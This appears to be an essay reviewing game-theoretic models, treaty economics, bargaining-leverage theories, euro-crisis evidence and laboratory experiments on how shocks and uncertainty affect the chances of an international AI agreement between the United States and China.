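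Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

The model describes only the outside option, the race that follows if talks fail. Nobody in it negotiates, so it doesn't support the veil of uncertainty argument. If ignorance makes that race safer, it also makes failed talks less frightening, which weakens one reason to sign an agreement.

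Emery-Xu and colleagues' model adds luck, so the better performer usually wins but not always. A parameter called decisiveness sets how often. With a performance lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% of the time at 6. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a competitor can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

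They agree that total ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge. Making capabilities public can lower or raise the risk, because two states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and start cutting corners on safety. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot.

Their historical examples cover all the combinations. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted without proof that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Americans who believed they were far behind began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the space race was close, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race. Most countries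 without nuclear weapons, knowing how far behind they are, have not tried to catch up.

These examples illustrate the model more than they test it. The space race was hasty, for instance, but the account of it mentions no safety measure that the Americans gave up. Countries without nuclear weapons also had other reasons to hold back, including the threat of retaliation and the offer of civilian technology.

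The early history of the atomic bomb is more relevant to shocks. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments could see a fairly clear path to a bomb, and they funded the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as rising decisiveness. An AI breakthrough could also raise decisiveness, and it might reveal at the same time that the race is close, which is the worst combination in their model.

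Two other papers address agreement more directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible leaves neither country certain of victory, whereas certainty might encourage the frontrunner to race. This supports the idea that not knowing who will win helps agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that works when the leader is known. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both end up better off, and no one has to enforce the pact. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

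### What environmental treaties add

Economists who study environmental treaties have examined this question more directly, because their models include the decision to join. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) found that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them, so early talks are more likely to succeed. They concluded that better science could have negative value.

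New information can leave a country worse off because, even if that country ignores the information, it cannot make other countries ignore it.

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, by Finus and Pintassilgo, uses a version of the model simple enough to work through with three countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts benefits one country by 1, another by 2 and the third by 3. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*²/2. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group, and each country outside it chooses the cut that is best for itself.

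Before any country knows how much it will benefit, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stays out cuts only 2 units while the others cut 4 each, and it also expects 18. The treaty holds only because the model assumes that a country joins when the two payoffs are equal.

If the countries instead learn their actual benefits before deciding whether to join, the one with a benefit of 1 stays out, because it would get nothing from the full treaty and 10.5 from staying out. The remaining two can't sustain a treaty between themselves either, because the one with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 inside it and 10 outside. Without a treaty, the combined payoff of the three countries falls from 54 to 29.

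Side payments reverse this result. The three countries need 10.5, 18 and 22.5 units to stay in, a total of 51, and the full treaty produces 54. The country that benefits most can therefore pay the one that benefits least and still come out ahead. The treaty now holds with 3 units to spare, which makes it more stable than the tie behind the veil. Finus and Pintassilgo find more generally that such transfers can make learning beneficial instead of harmful.

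Other changes to the model also affect the result. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph compared countries that learn before joining, countries that join first and learn before setting their cuts, and countries that never learn. In their models, never learning was usually best. But Finus and Pintassilgo found that the case against learning weakens when countries will share the benefits equally but don't know how large they will be, and when they don't know who will bear the costs. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the three-country model to any number of countries, and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

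In these models, not knowing who will win helps when countries differ in what they stand to gain and cannot compensate each other. That might describe AI well. A country that stays out of an AI treaty benefits from the others' caution, as a polluter outside an environmental treaty would, but it also gains ground on them. Compensation for that would have to be something like access to chips or technology, since cash hardly makes up for military inferiority.

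A treaty signed behind a veil may also lose members once the veil lifts. In the three-country example, the unlucky signatory eventually learns that the treaty gives it nothing. The model doesn't let it withdraw, but real treaties usually do. These economists assume that governments are risk-neutral, so their results do not depend on the logarithms in the Forethought example. The two approaches support the veil for different reasons, which slightly strengthens the case for it.

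### Kreps and the dangers of ambiguity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the dangerous time is the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or want, so they assume the worst and arm themselves. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because satellites cannot observe code.

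Her remedy is to reach AGI faster and more openly. She hopes governments will then use it to simulate crises and predict, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade.

The diagnosis has some historical support. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Ignorance also contributed to a race during the 1957 missile scare.

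But Kreps and Forethought mean different things by uncertainty. In Forethought's resource-sharing example, both powers have the same estimate of the odds. In Kreps's account, each government knows its own laboratories but has to guess about the other's, so their estimates can easily be incompatible, as when both put their own chances of winning at 95%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish shared from private ignorance, and in their model shared ignorance is never more dangerous than private ignorance. Both sides of this argument could therefore be right. Real AI races look more like Kreps's version, however, since each country knows more about its own programme than about its rival's, and this weakens the argument for the veil.

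Her remedy is harder to accept. She assumes that governments can already see benchmark results, computing power and other signs of progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If the first assumption is right, governments already have much of the clarity that speed is supposed to bring. She also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by hiding information, whatever the other does. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that computers will do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and going faster mainly leaves less time for safety work.

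### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint. They start from the premise held by supporters of a race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack before it is finished. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic, and even a controlled one would give a handful of people enormous power over their own country.

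In their game, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because 10 is better than 2, but a state that expects the other to race should also race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

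With these numbers, a state needs very little trust to hold back: it should do so if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But the numbers are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one in two. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help.

The models also show how a state might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China builds one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5% would lead it to hold back.

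*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar structure among companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up first.

Learning helps in both of these models because the players need to know how dangerous the technology is and whether their rivals are really holding back. An accident could reveal the danger, and inspections could show what rivals are doing, but the players would still be largely uncertain about who would win.

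The weak point is the assumption that governments mainly want to survive. Katzke and Futerman adopt it because they are criticising the case for racing on its own terms. A president who would enjoy dominating the world, or who thinks the risk of losing control is 0.1%, has different payoffs, and learning that the rival was behaving well would only convince him that he could race unopposed.

### How much can the winner take?

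Nearly all of these arguments depend on the prize being huge. In the same collection as Kreps, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence, because even a brilliant attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If so, a country that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade.

Suppose, then, that the winner gets 8,000 units and the loser keeps 2,000. With logarithmic utility, racing at even odds is worth 4,000 units to each side, and the surplus from a deal falls from 9,800 to 2,000. An even split suits both sides only if each one's chance of winning is between about 34% and 66%, so a modest lead is enough to rule it out. But no single violation would be decisive, so a deal based on balanced growth has a much better chance of holding.

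But governments may wrongly believe that the winner takes everything, and they will then bargain, race or attack as if it were true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible.

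## Who has leverage in bargaining between governments

When two governments would both gain from an agreement, they still have to settle who gets how much. Leverage is a government's ability to move the terms towards what it prefers. A shock can change who has leverage, so the event that makes a treaty possible may also determine which side the treaty favours.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two states can share 100 units if they agree, and their outside options are worth 40 to the first and 10 to the second. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 50. If they split it equally, each gets 25 on top of its outside option, so the first ends up with 65 and the second with 35.

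Several kinds of shock could change this result:

| Situation | First state's option | Second state's option | Surplus | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 and 35 |
| The first state loses 30 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 and 50 |
| The second state loses 10 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 and 30 |
| Both lose 10 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65 and 35 |
| The first state gains 55 | 95 | 10 | None | No deal |

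In the last row the two options add up to 105, which is more than there is to share.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and two states split equally whatever it adds to what they would get without one. The first state's share is then 50 plus half the difference between its no-deal outcome and the other state's. A shock that worsens both no-deal outcomes equally makes a deal more valuable but doesn't change its terms. If the shock hurts one state more, that state's need for a deal grows more, and the terms shift in the other's favor.

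A shock that hurts the stronger state is therefore the best kind for an even-handed treaty, because it increases the total gain from an agreement and makes the terms more equal. A shock that hurts only the weaker state also increases that gain, but the weaker state then has to accept a worse deal.

Political scientists often call the outside option the "reversion point". Frieden and Walter (2018), in *Analyzing Inter-State Negotiations in the Eurozone Crisis and Beyond*, point out that it is different in a crisis. In most talks about new cooperation, failure leaves things as they are, so the governments most eager for change have the least leverage. In a crisis, failure can lead to an outcome much worse than the status quo, and governments end up negotiating over who bears the costs.

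The equal split is only an assumption. *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union* (Finke and Bailer) uses a more general version in which each government has a weight that reflects its power. If the first state in the example has twice the second's weight, it gets two thirds of the surplus, and the division becomes about 73 and 27. The theories below describe what might change the outside options or the weights.

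### Dependence and patience

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one has power over the other. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a disruption hurts at first, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after the government has had time to adapt. A ban on chip exports to China might hurt Chinese AI companies within months. If Chinese factories could replace the chips within three years, the ban's leverage would last about that long.

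Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) applies similar reasoning to five major European bargains, from the Treaty of Rome to the Maastricht Treaty. He argues that the governments that stood to gain most from a deal conceded most to get it, and that the results can be explained mainly by what Germany, France and Britain wanted and how badly they wanted it. Five negotiations among much the same governments make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how often it works elsewhere.

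The more patient government also has more leverage. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with every round of delay. If each side values a deal in the next round at 90% of the same deal today, whoever makes the first offer gets about 53% of the total value. If a crisis makes the second side so desperate that it values next round's deal at only 50%, the first side gets 91% when it makes the opening offer and 82% when it doesn't.

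A state's leverage also depends on whether it can benefit from its outside option while talks continue. In Rubinstein's model, a state that could get 40 only by leaving the talks permanently would gain nothing by threatening to leave, because staying would bring it about 50. A state that receives 40 every year during the talks is in a much better position. The United States resembles this second state, since American companies keep building AI systems during negotiations.

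Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that patience can also prevent a deal. When governments care a lot about the future, they have more reason to keep their promises, because they would lose years of cooperation by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer.

Suppose a government prefers one draft treaty to another by 5 units a year and loses 5 units for each month of delay. If the treaty lasts two years, the better draft is worth 10 units more, so the government should hold out for no more than two months. If it lasts 30 years, the difference is 150 units, and holding out for up to 30 months could make sense.

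This conflicts with Young's view that long agreements are easier to negotiate because nobody can foresee whom they will favour. Fearon's problem arises only if governments can tell which draft suits them. A 30-year cap on computing power has an obvious loser in its first few years, whatever happens later, so governments would probably haggle over it for a long time. If governments had only a few months to agree on an AI treaty, a short term would work better, even though short terms have the renewal problem described earlier.

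### Tied hands at home

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede. Suppose the second state's parliament in the example will reject any deal that gives it less than 45 units. The first state would still accept, because the remaining 55 is more than its outside option of 40, so the second state gets 45 instead of 35. If the parliament insisted on 65, the first state would walk away, because it would be left with only 35.

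*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Robert Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with each other and with their own legislatures at the same time. A government's "win-set" is the range of deals that could be ratified at home. A small win-set improves a government's terms, but it also makes it more likely that no deal can be ratified in both countries. US treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which gives American negotiators a good excuse for refusing concessions but also makes other governments reasonably doubt that they can deliver a treaty.

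In July 2015, the Greek government held a referendum on the terms its European creditors had offered for more loans. Frieden and Walter report that 61% voted against the terms, which should have strengthened the government's bargaining position. But most Greeks were even more opposed to leaving the euro, and when the government had to choose between leaving and another tough package, it accepted the package. Frieden and Walter conclude that the vote weakened Greece's position because it revealed a bluff. They contrast this with Alternative for Germany, a party that openly campaigned for a German exit from the euro. It probably gave Germany some extra leverage because the party actually preferred failure to a deal.

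American senators can improve the terms of an AI treaty only if other governments believe the senators would be content without one. A frightening accident could make that harder to believe.

### Moving first, and cutting others off

Some states gain leverage by making it worse for others to refuse an agreement. Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). Suppose a country gets 30 units under the status quo, 20 as a member of a new agreement, and 10 as an outsider once the agreement exists. It would prefer no agreement. But if two larger countries sign one anyway, it can no longer get 30, so it joins and gets 20 instead of 10.

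Gruber used this to explain why Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States after the Americans had concluded one with Canada. Mexico's decision was voluntary in a sense. The evidence is hard to interpret because Mexican leaders also had their own reasons to want freer trade, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the Canadian deal. The mechanism is still plausible for AI. If Washington and Beijing agreed on safety rules and sold chips only to countries that adopted them, most other governments would sign up, whatever they thought of the rules.

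Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that governments can gain leverage from authority over the few hubs that global finance and communications run through. Such a government can watch what passes through a hub or cut a rival off from it. In 2012, after the EU adopted new sanctions under American pressure, the payment-messaging service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive money for its oil. Three years later, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The sanctions probably contributed, but Iran had also elected a new president who favoured a deal, so it is hard to say how much leverage the SWIFT cutoff provided. Using a hub this way also encourages the target, and others who fear being next, to build a way around it.

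### Packages and voting rules

Negotiators can sometimes rescue a deal by adding another issue. In the last row of the table, the states had options worth 105 between them and only 100 to share. If they add a trade deal worth 20, they have 120 to share and a surplus of 15, so the first state can get 102.5 and the second 17.5.

The best test of such linkage comes from military alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, collected records of failed alliance negotiations in Europe and combined them with an existing database of successful ones. He then used matching to compare otherwise similar negotiations in which a government had or had not offered to link another issue. Poast estimates that offering trade cooperation raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945, but he found no such benefit between 1815 and 1859.

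Including the failures makes this much better evidence than a collection of successful treaties. The evidence is still inconclusive, because governments may offer trade mainly when they sense that a deal is close, and matching cannot correct for that. The lack of an effect in the earlier period also suggests that linkage depends on offering something the other side values at the time.

Voting rules also affect leverage. If every government has to agree, the one that most dislikes the proposal can demand the biggest concession. Majority voting takes this power away, because the others can adopt the proposal without that government's vote.

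However, consensus rules protect weak states less than they appear to, because powerful states can leave and form a new agreement. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines world trade talks, in which every member had a veto on paper. At the end of the Uruguay Round in the 1990s, the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept the whole package of new rules. A country that refused would have lost the market access that the two largest economies had guaranteed it under the old agreement.

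### What studies of the euro crisis measured

The euro crisis is a good test of these theories because it put very unequal pressure on the negotiating governments. From 2010, borrowing became increasingly expensive for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, while Germany and the Netherlands could still borrow cheaply. Failure to agree risked national defaults and perhaps the end of the common currency.

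Frank Schimmelfennig's 2015 analysis, which Finke and Bailer discuss, treats the euro crisis negotiations as a game of chicken. All the governments wanted to avoid a collapse, but each wanted the others to make the concessions. They saved the euro on terms that "reflected German preferences predominantly". *Puzzled out*, a study of the negotiations over Greece's bailouts, likewise concludes that leverage came mainly from the ability to withstand failure, although Greece won some minor concessions.

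Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*. They recorded the positions of 28 governments on 39 disputed issues between 2010 and 2015 and placed each issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A government's score on each issue was 100 minus the distance between its initial position and the outcome. For example, Finland wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to take part in rescues by the EU's temporary bailout fund, Spain wanted to decide case by case, and France wanted the IMF kept out. The EU made IMF involvement the general rule, so Finland scored 100, Spain 50 and France 0.

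The average score was 60.8, and most countries scored between 55 and 75. Germany, France and Italy were among the five least successful. Larger economies did no better than smaller ones. Governments with sceptical voters or powerful parliaments had no advantage either, contrary to what Schelling's and Putnam's work suggests. Success was also not consistently related to measures of how badly the crisis had hit a country. Governments did better when their position was near the average, and better still when they agreed with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Those that shared the Commission's position ended up 38 points closer to what they wanted. Both advantages were larger when governments decided by majority.

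The disagreement arises partly because the score does not measure leverage very well. A government scores 100 if it asks only for what it would have got anyway, but 50 if it asks for something unattainable and moves the others halfway towards it. Lundgren and colleagues checked this by comparing the outcomes with a simple model's predictions, and found that Germany had moved outcomes further towards its own position than any other country had.

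Their data also leave out issues that were never negotiated, such as eurobonds (debt guaranteed by the whole eurozone), which Germany kept off the agenda. Germany's fear of a collapse may also have weakened its bargaining position. Chancellor Angela Merkel said publicly that if the euro failed, Europe would fail, which made it hard for her to threaten to let the euro fail. *State Interests and Bargaining Power in the Reform of the Eurozone*, by Dellmuth, Lundgren and Tallberg, found a similarly even spread of success, but it used data from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

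Finke and Bailer used these data to compare several bargaining models on three reform packages. In 2012, when market pressure differed most between governments, the model that gave less weight to governments in financial trouble came closest to the actual result. Germany and its allies kept financial transfers low, but compromised on spending rules and failed to get the European Court of Justice to enforce them. France could still borrow cheaply and used its position to shield the indebted countries.

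In the earlier package, the desperate countries won large loans because Germany also feared what would happen without the loans. Governments passed the later package as ordinary EU law. Market pressure hardly mattered in that case, and the Commission got much of what it wanted because only it could propose the text.

Finke and Bailer say they have too few independent cases for a statistical test. The evidence still supports the general result that a crisis weakens the governments it hits hardest, at least while the pressure lasts. But the support is weaker than the popular story of German dominance would suggest. The political scientist Schild similarly explains the shifting influence of France and Germany over 20 years by changes in how much each depended on the other and how damaging it was to leave things as they were.

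Leverage also doesn't fully explain how a crisis ends. Schimmelfennig, in *European Integration in Crisis*, compares the euro crisis with the crisis over the Schengen area, where people travel without border checks. The conflicts between governments were similar, but only the euro crisis led to much deeper integration. He attributes the difference to earlier decisions, which had made the euro countries more interdependent and given common institutions more capacity to act. AI has almost no such institutions, so an AI crisis might end more like the Schengen crisis.

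### American chips, Chinese minerals and company secrets

The United States' lead in AI improves its outside option, meaning what it can expect without a deal, and this lets it demand most of the gains from any agreement. An AI accident on American soil could do more to bring about a treaty than one anywhere else, because it would worsen the outside option of the country with the most reason to refuse.

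The United States can also make China's alternative to an agreement worse. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, explain that AI needs algorithms, data and computing power. The first two are easy to copy or steal, but the supply chain for advanced chips has several chokepoints. American export controls exploit these chokepoints to make racing harder for China. This should get the United States better terms in a negotiation, provided that it is willing to relax the controls in return for concessions. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it a reason to build its own chips but not to sign a treaty.

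China also has a chokepoint, since it refines the great majority of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new export controls on them. Within weeks, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

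The episode suggests that each country can hurt the other quickly enough to get a concession. But the resulting truce covered only the chokepoints themselves and set no limits on AI. Beijing could link minerals to an AI treaty, but the threat weakens as other countries open refineries, which takes years.

AI companies can affect the bargain without taking part in the negotiations, because governments often depend on them to learn what their own country's laboratories can do. Suppose a deal would give the United States and China 100 units to share, and without one they would really get 40 and 10. If American companies persuade Washington that it would get 60 without a deal, and Chinese companies persuade Beijing that it would get 45, the two governments expect a total of 105 without a deal and refuse to share 100. Neither country's companies have to lie very much to cause this, and they have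 commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

The euro crisis offers some evidence that industries can shape what governments ask for. Frieden and Walter report a study that found that the interests of banks and other financial firms strongly influenced national positions, while public opinion did not, even though the crisis had angered many voters. If negotiations over AI work the same way, a public outcry after an accident might change what politicians say more than what their negotiators demand.

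A visible accident can still weaken the companies, because their government can see that something went wrong. The effect is much smaller if the company that caused the accident has the only logs of what happened.

### Whether middle powers can create leverage

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, France, India and Japan, which matter in world politics but do not lead in AI. Leicht thinks they have "no leverage and no technocratic edge" in negotiations with the United States and China, because they know and care less about AI. He adds that the two leading countries might see any proposal from a middle power as a ploy to catch up. A middle power that annoyed the United States could also lose access to American chips and models.

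His own account leaves them one opening, which is to link AI to the factories, bases and help with export controls that he thinks Washington wants, just as European governments once linked trade to alliances. But a single country is usually easy to replace.

Suppose the United States needs one facility, worth 30 units to it, and any of ten countries could host it. Negotiating separately, the countries would undercut each other until they got almost nothing. As a bloc, they could split the 30 units equally with the United States and get 15, or 1.5 each. But the United States could then offer one member 3 units to leave the bloc and host the facility, which would double that member's share and save the United States 12 units.

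A coalition is sturdier if its members supply different things that the leaders cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could in theory stop the AI race, but they don't have much leverage over the United States, which controls things they need even more. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on the United States for their defence. At American urging, the Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019.

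Some proposals would have European states form a coalition that any country can join. The members would pool their computing power under a joint body and announce in advance which AI projects they would act against. This could make racing less attractive to those in the lead, and open membership would make the coalition look less like a plot to catch up. The plan depends on members being willing to endure retaliation and staying together through elections in many countries.

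Leicht is probably right about what any one middle power can do at present. He is less convincing about what they can do together, especially if their governments have come to care more about AI since he wrote. The euro crisis results also show that smaller countries can do well, but they did so inside institutions that the larger ones could not easily leave. Lundgren and colleagues found signs that well-connected governments got more of what they wanted, whatever the size of their economies. That fits the more modest role Leicht gives to countries such as Switzerland and Qatar, which could host talks and broker terms.

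An AI disaster would make the governments in a coalition more eager for a treaty, but a government desperate for a treaty has less leverage over its terms. They would do better to organise before a disaster, although few voters would reward them for it then.

### Technology in return for restraint

In the pact that Stafford and Trager propose, the leader gives the laggard technology in exchange for restraint. Cash would be simpler, but the laggard would refuse instalments because it can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing.

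Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close. In the model, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The laggard therefore keeps its outside option as long as the deal lasts.

In one worked case with high stakes, the deal holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead of the laggard. If the gap is one, the laggard thinks it can win and prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader does not fear the laggard enough to share anything. A sudden American breakthrough could therefore destroy such a deal by widening the gap, and the theft of an American model could destroy it by narrowing the gap. A Chinese advance that reduced the gap from three to two would make a deal possible. The exact numbers apply only within the model, but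 the case illustrates how a surprise can help or hurt the chances of a deal, depending on the size of the gap beforehand.

Fear of accidents makes the bargain easier. In the model, a failure by either side harms both, and the leader shares only technology it has already tested. If failures are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing even when it is far ahead, to stop the laggard from running dangerous experiments. An accident that persuaded Washington of this danger might make it more generous towards Beijing, even though the accident would not make Beijing any stronger.

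The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part and that some critics blame the assistance for spreading weapons technology.

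The precedent is weaker for a bargain between the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation, combined with rules on use, the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. But they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of such a technology when they had no ready substitute for it. Non-proliferation inspections have also fallen mostly on regional powers, because the great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. So the countries that accepted restraint in exchange for technology were mainly those with little chance of matching the leaders.

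China would be giving up much more than Egypt did. The leader in the model never shares its final discovery, so the laggard is agreeing to come second in the race for the most powerful AI. That makes sense only for a country that expects to lose anyway. The two sides would also have to find AI technology that is valuable enough to trade but does not help build dangerous AI. Nuclear engineers can at least distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by how enriched it is, but an AI model that designs medicines may also be good at designing toxins. In a test that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, researchers at a small drug company used their AI methods to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours.

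## Laboratory experiments and crisis simulations

Researchers cannot stage an AI disaster to see how governments respond, so they use laboratory experiments, in which students receive real money and face a shared danger, and simulations, in which officials and experts act out a crisis. The experiments are more rigorous, and they suggest that a frightening event does little to increase cooperation if nobody learns from it where the danger begins.

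### Knowing where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, report an experiment on a shared danger with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could give the group up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip given paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a set threshold, each player lost about €15.

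Before giving anything, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. Some groups knew exactly how many chips they needed and how much they could lose, while others knew only a range.

| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledge | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
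| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

Students who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but gave only about half of what they had promised. Only four of their 20 groups gave enough to have any chance of escaping, between 7% and 20%, and none of the four escaped.

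The incentives explain most of this. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players are giving 15 each, a student who holds back five of the expensive chips saves €4.75 but loses €15, so it pays to keep the promise. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, the student gets back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group gains from each chip, but each player would rather someone else bought it.

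The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip reduces the risk of loss. In a follow-up with 500 students, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculated that groups should cooperate as long as the range was no wider than 15.8 chips. This is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs after its €0.05 return. When the range was 145 to 155, four of the ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. The share of students who gave what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened.

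The two papers probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Their results for a threshold of 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 are identical, which suggests that the second paper reused those groups.

These results are compatible with Young's view that uncertainty helps negotiators, because he meant uncertainty about who will gain. The students didn't know where the danger began, but they all had the same money, costs and potential losses, so no rule could have favoured anyone. When governments don't know where the danger begins, each one's restraint does less for its own safety, and it is tempted to cheat. An AI treaty would be easiest if governments knew how capable a system could become before its developers lost control of it, but not which country would build it first. An AI accident could easily leave that limit as uncertain as before.

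The second row of the table is more encouraging, because it suggests that governments needn't agree on how bad a disaster would be. However, every student had a reason to contribute, because even a €10 loss was worth avoiding. Governments in 2026 also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

An earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008 is closer to that disagreement. Groups of six students, each given €40, had to collect €120 between them, or €20 per player. If a group failed, its members had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the group. None of the ten groups facing a 10% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and five of ten at 90%. At 10%, paying nothing made financial sense, since a player who did so would keep €36 on average. At 50%, paying and not paying were worth the same. This is fairly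 good evidence for the shared-alarm route, because groups cooperated more when they had more to fear. But half the groups still failed at 90%, in a game where players couldn't talk to each other.

### What a warning can do

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, came closer to testing a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a similar game over ten rounds, again in groups of six that lost 90% of their remaining money if they failed. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was $84 to $156, and others that it was $108 to $132.

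The versions can be compared fairly by counting the groups that gave at least $120, the average threshold in all of them. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold gave that much, compared with three of the ten that never learned more about it. The count was four of ten with the vaguer warning and seven of ten with the more precise one. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the amounts people gave, because groups with the more precise warning contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups with no warning.

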